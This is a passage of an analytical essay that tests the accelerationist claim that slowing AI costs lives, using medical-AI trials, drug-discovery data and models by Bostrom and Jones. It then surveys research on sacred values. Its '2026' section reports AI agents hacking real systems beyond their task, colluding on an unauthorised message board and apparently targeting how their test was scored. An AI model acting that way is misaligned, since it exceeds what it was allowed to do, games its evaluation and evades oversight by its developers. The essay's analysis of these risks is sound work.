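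In medicine, randomised trials give stronger evidence, though few measure deaths. The largest, in Sweden, covered nearly 106,000 women who came for breast screening. In one group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

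Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some would never have done harm. A better sign is a fall in interval cancers, which appear between screenings because the earlier one missed them or they grew quickly. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 without it. But the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's target of ruling out a 20% increase, but it doesn't show a decrease. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

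The clearest evidence on deaths comes from a trial of 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor if a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial whose main result was a mortality benefit. To prevent 1% of the world's deaths, hospitals would have to use the software, with the same effect, on 90 million patients a year, which is a large number but not an absurd one.

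Other hospital tools have done worse. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes two programs that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the first, TREWS, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the comparison was not randomized, and clinicians who respond quickly may give better care in other ways. In an outside test, the second program, which the software company Epic supplies to many hospitals, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

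### Drugs designed with AI

When accelerationists talk about deaths from delay, they usually mean deaths that new cures could prevent. The AI-designed drug closest to approval is probably Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda says that about 70% of patients in its main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and it expects an FDA decision in early 2027. According to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate of a rival pill. The drug is a real success for patients, but it would save very few lives because psoriasis rarely kills anyone directly.

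Rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is meant to treat a much deadlier disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico's software picked out the protein that the drug blocks and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was mainly a safety test, and each dose group had fewer than about 20 patients. The company is now starting a year-long trial with 320 patients.

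In the wider record, AI seems to help chemists make molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but it has not yet been shown to identify which ones will treat disease. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, drugs from companies built around AI pass the first phase of human trials 80% to 90% of the time, well above the usual rate. About 40% pass the second phase, which is the first serious test of whether a drug works. That is roughly the usual rate. These figures come from only about 60 molecules. IQVIA (2026), which sells clinical trial services to drug companies, found a first-phase success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small firms. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several disappointments, including Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy.

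### Trials, approval and use

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said AI can take a project from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico found its target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030.

Clinical development has not been getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives its typical length as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. IQVIA (2026) attributes much of this time to slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials. Insilico says that early-stage drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, and that it settles on a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average. The candidate still has to go through safety studies before human trials. If those studies and the ten years of clinical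 development take as long as before, AI would cut one to three years from a process that takes 13 or more.

Long drug trials push the harm from a pause in AI further into the future without making it smaller. If a laboratory discovers a drug a year late, its ten years of trials start a year late, and patients get the drug a year late.

A slowdown would lead to fewer deaths if drug companies already have more promising candidates than they have patients or money to test. A year with fewer new candidates would then leave the trials as full as before, and patients would lose little. But the failures in second-phase trials suggest a shortage of reliable ideas about what causes a disease. If better AI would supply those ideas, h could be high even though the trials are slow.

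Accelerationists can also argue that AI would shorten the trials themselves. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made this case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a lot of patients. In a standard trial design, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Covid-19 vaccines went from the virus's published genome to authorisation in under a year because they worked well, the disease was widespread and governments paid for several steps to run at once.

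Some waiting is unavoidable, though. The Swedish screening trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and could not report on interval cancers until January 2026, because the researchers had to wait two years for those cancers to appear. A more intelligent system could have shortened that wait only by predicting the cancers.

An AI tool can perform well on its own without helping the people who use it. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem in this trial was how the doctors used the model, which a stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix. Better diagnosis would help many people. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people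 a year in the United States alone.

Many people also die of diseases that medicine can already treat. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics usually cure it. AI might help clinics find people with the disease, but many of them mainly need a clinic they can reach and a steady supply of drugs.

### Which AI would a slowdown slow?

Nearly all the systems described so far do one job. A halt in training frontier models would not take Waymo's cars off the road, stop hospitals from using software that reads mammograms or electrocardiograms, or end Insilico's trial. Researchers could keep using every general model already released, and would probably keep finding new uses for them. We would lose only the extra benefit that newer models would have brought, so f could be fairly low.

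Rules that sound milder could have a much larger effect. A law requiring a licence for every AI system whose errors could injure someone would not cover most chatbots, but it would cover the electrocardiogram software, which has the best evidence of saving lives. The European Union's AI Act already classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which will bring extra duties for their makers. Liability can have a similar effect. If a hospital has to pay when AI misses a cancer but rarely pays when a radiologist does, its lawyers may advise it to switch the AI off.

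A limit on electricity or new data centres would probably fall between these cases. Training the largest models takes far more computing power than running a screening tool, so a limit on large training runs would spare most medical software. A general shortage of chips would raise costs for everyone, and a small medical company might be less able to pay them than a frontier laboratory.

These differences change f in the formula. If a fifth of the advances needed new general models, a one-year halt in training them would make f 0.2, and 63,000 lives would be lost with the other quantities as in the example. A licensing rule that held up all new AI for a year would raise f to 1 and lead to the loss of 315,000 lives. So a law not aimed at frontier models could lead to five times as many deaths as the training pause that accelerationists most often attack.

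Licensing can also save lives, which the formula leaves out. A regulator that demanded independent testing might have kept Epic's sepsis program out of hospitals until it worked. Sánchez also reports a study in which doctors became worse at finding precancerous growths without AI after using it routinely. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, but the study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

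### Do general models drive medical research?

Accelerationists reply that the line between general and specialised AI is disappearing. A general model can read thousands of papers, suggest an experiment and write the software to analyse the results, so researchers who build specialised tools now depend on general ones too. If they are right, f is close to 1 even for a narrow pause.

There is some evidence that general AI models can help with medical research. In 2025 Google described an "AI co-scientist" built on its general model Gemini. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. It also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matched an unpublished result that a group at Imperial College London had reached after years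 of work. The match is less impressive because part of the answer was in the group's earlier papers. Still, connecting published facts is a large part of research, and general models are good at it.

The evidence against the accelerationist claim is mostly an absence of results. Zasocitinib and rentosertib both came from software made for chemistry and biology, and both projects began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But clinical development takes about ten years, so a drug that a general model helped to find in 2025 would not normally reach patients before the mid-2030s. The drugs now in late trials therefore can't show whether accelerationists are right.

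*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes AI agents that quickly summarise the literature, spot contradictions and form new hypotheses, and it estimates how much general models could speed up research as laboratories do it now. This is a sensible way to avoid wild guesses, but it leaves out the possibility accelerationists care about most, that AI would change how research works.

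### Who forecasts large gains?

The boldest forecasts come from people who sell AI. In his essay, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and that cancer deaths might fall by 95% or more. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so that fall alone would raise s to about 15%. With the other quantities as in the example, a year's delay would then result in about 2.4 million more deaths. Amodei's company gains customers and investors if people believe him, but it also asked in 2026 for the option to slow frontier development, which a sales motive alone would not explain.

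Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and is a leading expert on AI in biology, but he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs. Zhavoronkov thinks the protein that rentosertib blocks may play a part in more than 60 diseases and in ageing itself, though he has a financial interest in the drug. He says his company needs several more experiments to prove the protein's role in ageing.

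These interests are a reason to discount the forecasts, but they don't make them false, and the people who know most about a technology often work for the companies that make it. A better test is whether a forecast explains how an advance would get through trials and reach patients. Amodei's essay tries to explain this, which makes it more useful than a promise to cure every disease.

The quantities in the formula also tend to rise and fall together. Someone who expects AI to become a better scientist than any human will think that it prevents more deaths, that more advances depend on it and that it overcomes more of the obstacles. With s at 10% and both f and h at 0.9, each year of delay leads to about 5 million deaths. Someone who expects AI to be a useful set of tools might choose 0.5%, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives about 19,000. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how powerful AI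 will become. The case for hurrying is strongest if AI becomes powerful enough to transform medicine, but many people who want to slow AI fear systems that powerful.

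## What if AI itself could kill?

The estimates so far count only the people who would die because AI came later. Advocates of a slowdown mostly worry that AI itself might kill people, possibly everyone. A full estimate should count both kinds of death.

### The break-even risk

Let N be the number of people alive, L the lives lost to a slowdown, and Δp the amount by which the slowdown lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The slowdown saves lives on balance if

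N × Δp > L

The worked example put L at 157,500 for a delay of one year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, Δp has to exceed

157,500 / 8,200,000,000 = 0.000019

That is about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 52,000. The threshold rises if AI would save more people.

| What AI would do for health | Lives lost to a one-year slowdown | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a useful set of tools | 19,000 | 0.0002 points |
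| Save lives as in the worked example | 157,500 | 0.002 points |
| Transform medicine | 5.1 million | 0.06 points |
| Prevent every death | 63 million | 0.77 points |

Even the last threshold is below one point, because extinction would kill about 130 times as many people as die in a year.

Whether a one-year pause could reach these thresholds depends on the size of the danger and the speed of safety research. If the chance of extinction is 5% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the chance falls by 0.5 percentage points, which is enough in every row except the last. If the chance is 1% and a year removes a hundredth of it, the chance falls by 0.01 points, which is enough only in the first two rows. Someone who puts the whole danger at one in a million should reject the pause in every row, since even removing the danger entirely would lower the chance by only 0.0001 points. A pause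 could also increase the danger, and then both the delay and the added danger would lose lives.

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower or raise the threshold. If each patient AI saves gains ten years and extinction would cut the average life short by about 40, the threshold in the worked example falls to about 0.0005 points. But if AI would soon end ageing, someone who dies just before then loses centuries, and the threshold rises towards the value in the last row of the table. It doesn't rise much further because extinction would take the same centuries from everyone else.

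### Counting people who don't exist yet

Neither calculation includes future generations. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) includes them, and begins with an argument for speed that seems overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them means the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, Bostrom estimated, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

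In "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put safety first, which may surprise effective accelerationists who dream of climbing the Kardashev scale. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes a tiny share of what they offer, but extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he valued a cut of one percentage point in existential risk at more than ten million years of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

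The argument assumes that well-being adds up across people and that future lives count as much as present ones. It also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", so a post-humanist could say that an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds had avoided an existential catastrophe. That position would risk a great deal on the unproven claim in the Notes that evolution weeds out unconscious machines.

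People who care only about those who already exist face a harder choice, because they need humanity to survive but also need the benefits to arrive before the people they care about die. Bostrom noted this in 2003 and returned to it in 2026.

### The case for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to arrive. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because these people will die of something else if nobody builds it.

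His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

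so any x below 97% is acceptable. If AI raised the remaining years only from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

But the choice between now and never is artificial. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. So in his next model, people can wait while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are the waits that give the highest life expectancy.

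| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the danger is high and research is neither very slow nor very fast. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and the job is soon done if it is very fast.

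These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of the risk a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again, and if extra years matter somewhat less to people who already have many, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom says such changes don't overturn his basic result. That is true of the general pattern, but a government couldn't use this model to set a launch date.

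The death rate he assumes also favours speed. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year so that people have an average of 40 years left. Only about 0.77% of people actually die in a year, because many are young and most deaths come late in life. When the starting risk is low, a one-year delay must cut it by about 2.4 percentage points to break even at his rate, but only about 0.7 points at the actual rate. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, some waiting is worthwhile under his formula once the starting risk passes 19%, or about 6% with the actual death rate. The correction matters less for long delays, since more people would grow old while they waited.

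Bostrom's most realistic model has two stages. In the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, it exists but nobody has released it widely, so they can test it directly, and he assumes that safety improves fastest then. If launching a system now would carry a 5% risk, the best pause in the model is about four months. At 20%, it is 1.3 years. In many versions, it is also best to go faster in the first stage, and Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

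Accelerationists can find a good deal of support in this paper, including its argument that the old and the sick usually have the most to gain from an early launch. But it does not support the manifesto's claim that any deceleration leads to deaths. The paper uses assumptions that make delay very harmful and still finds that a well-timed pause often saves years of life.

### Would people accept the operation?

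If AI starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch in one of Bostrom's fuller models comes when the chance is still about 21%. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks Bostrom ignores what people want for future generations. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

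The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of billions of people who had not agreed, many of them young and healthy. Readers made a similar complaint under a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and one added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide. He also said he would not endorse concern for existing people alone as the whole of ethics, but thought it might be part of a better view.

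Another reader defended him by pointing out that birth rates are falling and that politicians argue mostly about the interests of people now alive. This is reasonable evidence that most people care more about their families than about the distant future, but it doesn't show that they would risk their children's lives for a chance at a much longer life of their own.

### More income or more years

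In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) first models an AI that raises income by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see which factors matter. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and they should stop immediately.

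If they go ahead, they become richer, and life becomes more valuable to them. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under one common assumption, logarithmic utility, incomes have to rise 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value faster, as many economists assume (a risk aversion of 2 in the standard formula), people should stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

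Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble. With a risk aversion of 2 and income growth of 10% a year, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite income would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because there is a maximum to how much people can enjoy. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%. He explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so they don't lose value the way extra income does.

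This helps accelerationists who expect AI to cure diseases and hurts those who argue mainly from economic growth. Andreessen makes both arguments, but his case for accepting a serious risk of extinction depends almost entirely on medicine.

If Jones gives future generations much more weight, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite income falls to about 3% without medical gains. It rises to 91% when AI halves the death rate, since all later generations would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* because the two make different comparisons. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, while *Astronomical Waste* compares reaching the same future sooner or later, and only the latter comparison fits a temporary slowdown.

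Jones acknowledges leaving out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added safety gains from pausing, and after the code was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that some pause was best in certain cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier weighed the danger of launching AI against other dangers to humanity that accumulate while people wait. Binder was surprised how easily risks of a few per cent could be worth taking, and worried that selfish decision-makers should accept even higher ones. This is uncomfortable for both sides, because the people deciding may accept a higher risk than the public should want.

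Jones also admits that his calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would find the first much worse because nobody would be left to recover, so they should set lower limits on acceptable risk than he does.

### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into real computer systems. In the largest case, in July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out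 how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work that summer. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model.

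These cases show that capable agents sometimes go well beyond what their developers allow, and that developers can be slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The cases don't show that any AI wants to kill people or could do it, because the agents were pursuing narrow goals and breaking into a website is very far from destroying humanity.

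How much these incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person thought before. If such incidents are ten times as likely in a world where AI will kill everyone as in one where it won't, someone who put the risk at 1% should now put it at about 9%. Someone who put it at one in a million should move to one in 100,000, which is still too low to justify the one-year slowdown in the worked example. Ten is only an illustration, and the true ratio could be close to one if mistakes in testing explain most of the incidents.

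### Is the risk negligible?

Accelerationists usually say the danger of extinction is negligible. In the worked example, to reject a one-year slowdown on that ground, they would need to be confident that it could not lower the risk by even one part in 52,000. That is a lot of confidence to have about machines nobody has built. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control at 5%. Researchers have no proven skill at forecasting this, and the figure could be far too high, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for the danger to be negligible here.

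The claim is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's hopes. Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it would bring enormous gains. An AI that could cure every disease would probably understand biology well enough to create new diseases.

A better accelerationist argument is that a slowdown wouldn't reduce the danger, however great that danger is. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists several ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development could move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once it ended. These are serious objections, and anyone who proposes a pause should explain how to avoid these problems. But the objections concern how a pause is designed, and they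 would be much weaker if the leading developers took part and the pause was short.

### Does evolution favour intelligence?

Beff and bayeslord also answer "AGI alarmists" with their prediction that higher intelligence will prevail. They add that humans would never have appeared if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks". That is true, but some species lose out. Several other kinds of human lived on Earth 100,000 years ago, and ours is the only one left. If AI is the next fork, their argument implies that AI will do well, but it gives no reason to think that people will survive alongside it.

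Selection also favours whatever the environment rewards, which may differ from what anyone wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a possible example, if METR is right that they were targeting the scoring system. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a model that learns to look for the source of the reward has adapted well to its training without becoming more useful to them.

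The Notes also warn that trying to keep humanity in a "static equilibrium" would end in disaster. This is a good argument against stopping technology for ever, but a one-year pause in training frontier models would leave most of science and industry free to carry on.

### Would many AIs check one another?

A more practical answer is that no AI could take over if many competing systems existed, because the others would stop it. The Hugging Face case gives this some support, since the company disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An independent target with its own reasons to investigate can catch what a developer misses.

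But hundreds of the agents cooperated instead of checking one another, even though their developers had tried to keep them apart. This was one test of one company's agents, and rival companies' systems might behave differently. Still, many similar AI systems aren't the same as many independent guards, especially if developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

Competition could also disappear if AI began to speed up its own development. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, describes how a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If progress suddenly accelerates, the leader could get many years' worth of progress ahead of its rivals, and they would no longer be able to restrain it.

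Adding developers also adds chances for something to go wrong. If each of ten developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody could contain, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Accelerationists can reply that the other nine would contain it. That is plausible for a hacking attack, because defenders can often repair the damage. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus, because even if a friendly AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to make it and give it to billions.

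### Is central control the greater danger?

Accelerationists often say they fear a world government with the power to stop AI more than they fear AI. Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. He worries too that governments would exempt their armed forces, shifting AI development from civilian companies to the military.

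The calculation should include this risk. A one-year pause that cuts the risk from AI by 0.5 percentage points may still be worthwhile if it raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.1 points, but probably not if it raises that chance by one point. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number, but a global regime with no end date would be more dangerous than a pause lasting a few months.

The objection doesn't apply to every kind of slowdown. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use part of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He also describes a limited deal in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. That would be more intrusive than a company's own decision, but much less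 intrusive than a world government. Ord thinks an agreement between the two countries could become more plausible as the dangers become visible.

### What is left of the murder claim

If AI-caused extinction is a real possibility, it is false that any slowing of AI leads to more deaths, because a short pause at the right moment could save far more people than it lost. This is true even under Bostrom's assumptions, which make delay very harmful.

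The claim that a slowdown can cause avoidable deaths still holds, and it is strongest against rules that delay AI that has no realistic way of causing human extinction. Software that reads electrocardiograms won't wipe out humanity, so a lower risk of extinction could not justify a law that kept it out of hospitals for a year, though testing might justify the delay if it caught enough faulty programs. The accelerationist case is also fairly strong against a permanent ban, if AI would greatly extend lives. If AI only made people richer, Jones's limit of 4.9% suggests that a fairly small extinction risk would justify doing without it.

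If "murder" also covers people who speed AI up, they could be responsible for far more deaths than those who slow it down. A company that launched a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone would be responsible for 410 million expected deaths, about 2,600 times the number in the worked example.

Accelerationists can still consistently condemn a one-year pause on frontier models if they are sure it would do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Their condemnation then depends on a forecast about AI and how well a pause would work. If that forecast is the reason for their view, evidence that it was wrong ought to change their minds.

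## How can a non-negotiable value be told from strong rhetoric?

Two accelerationists may both call a slowdown murder even if only one of them could be persuaded otherwise by new evidence. It is hard to tell which one from what they say. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly by asking people about forests, organ transplants and disputed land.

### Values that people refuse to trade

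Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for other things, especially money. In *Protected Values* (1997), they proposed that such values come from rules about how to act that hold whatever the results. Someone with a protected value for old forests tends to say that cutting down a small one is as bad as cutting down a large one. He thinks he shouldn't buy shares in a logging company, even if his purchase would make no difference to the trees. An offer of money for the forest makes him angry, and he may insist that nobody has to choose between forests and other goods.

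Philip Tetlock and his colleagues defined a "sacred value" as one that a community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance" (quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues). Tetlock distinguished a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, from a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. But if he had to choose between two boys who both needed the liver, participants thought better of him for taking his time.

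A moral conviction is a view that someone sees as a matter of basic right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people regard such views as true for everyone, and that authorities and friends have comparatively little influence on those views. Skitka's *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction* adds that people with moral convictions are less willing to compromise and more accepting of violence. But a moral conviction doesn't always rule out trade-offs. A doctor can be morally convinced that every life counts and still decide which of two patients gets the last bed.

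### Offering money for holy land

Most of the early experiments asked American students about imaginary choices. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, questioned people with a great deal at stake: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises on offer. The researchers called participants "moral-absolutists" if they said no benefit to their people, however great, could justify a compromise. Among settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up land. Among students, 54% were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. About four in five refugees were absolutists about the right to return.

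The researchers then randomly divided each group into thirds. One third judged a peace deal with a painful compromise, another judged the same deal with an added benefit, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Who judged it | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
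| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Israelis live free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
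| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The added benefit made participants who were not absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition to the deal, as an economist would expect. It made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence.

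Symbolic concessions that brought no material gain still softened the absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by almost half. Settlers' odds of strongly supporting a violent response fell by three quarters, and refugees' odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by almost half. Participants did not think the concessions made peace more likely to work, so a calculation about the outcome probably doesn't explain the change.

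The deals were hypothetical, and some of the payments were small. A billion dollars a year was about $140 per Israeli, which might offend someone who would consider a much larger sum. But the offers of a life without violence were not small, and they backfired too. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be absolutists, so something else about those people may explain their reactions.

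A value can become sacred without religious roots. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, reports the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). If a country can come to see a technology as sacred, a movement presumably can too. Offering its members subsidies in return for a pause would then make them angrier, while admitting that delay might let patients die could soften their opposition.

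Later work suggests that such refusals don't always prevent a deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* surveyed representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians about 256 possible deals, and both groups preferred 55 to the status quo. The deals that both sides liked best brought practical benefits such as freedom of movement, and some also included recognition of Israel as a Jewish state. The absolutists in the earlier experiments rejected a similar recognition, so a population can favour a compromise that its most committed members find intolerable. According to *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on fighters, trying to buy off the most committed could backfire, though calculation also plays a part in conflicts.

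### When an absolute refusal gives way

People sometimes call a value absolute because they haven't thought of an exception. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 63 people, mostly students, about harms such as causing the extinction of fish species. Many answered that no benefit could justify them. The researchers then asked some participants to imagine a benefit that would. The share of absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the questions where participants had done this, and stayed about the same on the others, at 46% and then 47%.

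Most of the exceptions traded like for like, such as one species for several others. In another experiment, participants played a president who had to cut one of two government programmes, both of which they had called untouchable. In 66% of cases, they thought it would not be immoral to cut either one. But in 23% of cases they said such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither programme was untouchable. People also called fewer values absolute when the harm was small or unlikely.

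These results fit with the Middle East experiments if many people make absolute statements without thinking them through, but some mean them. A student loses nothing by giving up a view about fish, whereas a settler who gives up land may lose his home. Even among the students, about a third of the answers remained absolute after the challenge.

Indifference to quantity is a less reliable sign than the early work suggested. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* found this indifference with one method of questioning, but with another, people with protected values paid more attention to quantity than others did. How people reason at the time also matters. In *Why do some people refuse to compromise their positions* (2025), time pressure made participants rely more on rules than on outcomes, and encouraging them to reason from rules made them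 less willing to compromise on political questions. So a post written during a quarrel is weaker evidence of a non-negotiable value than a considered answer to an interviewer.

### Moral opposition to AI

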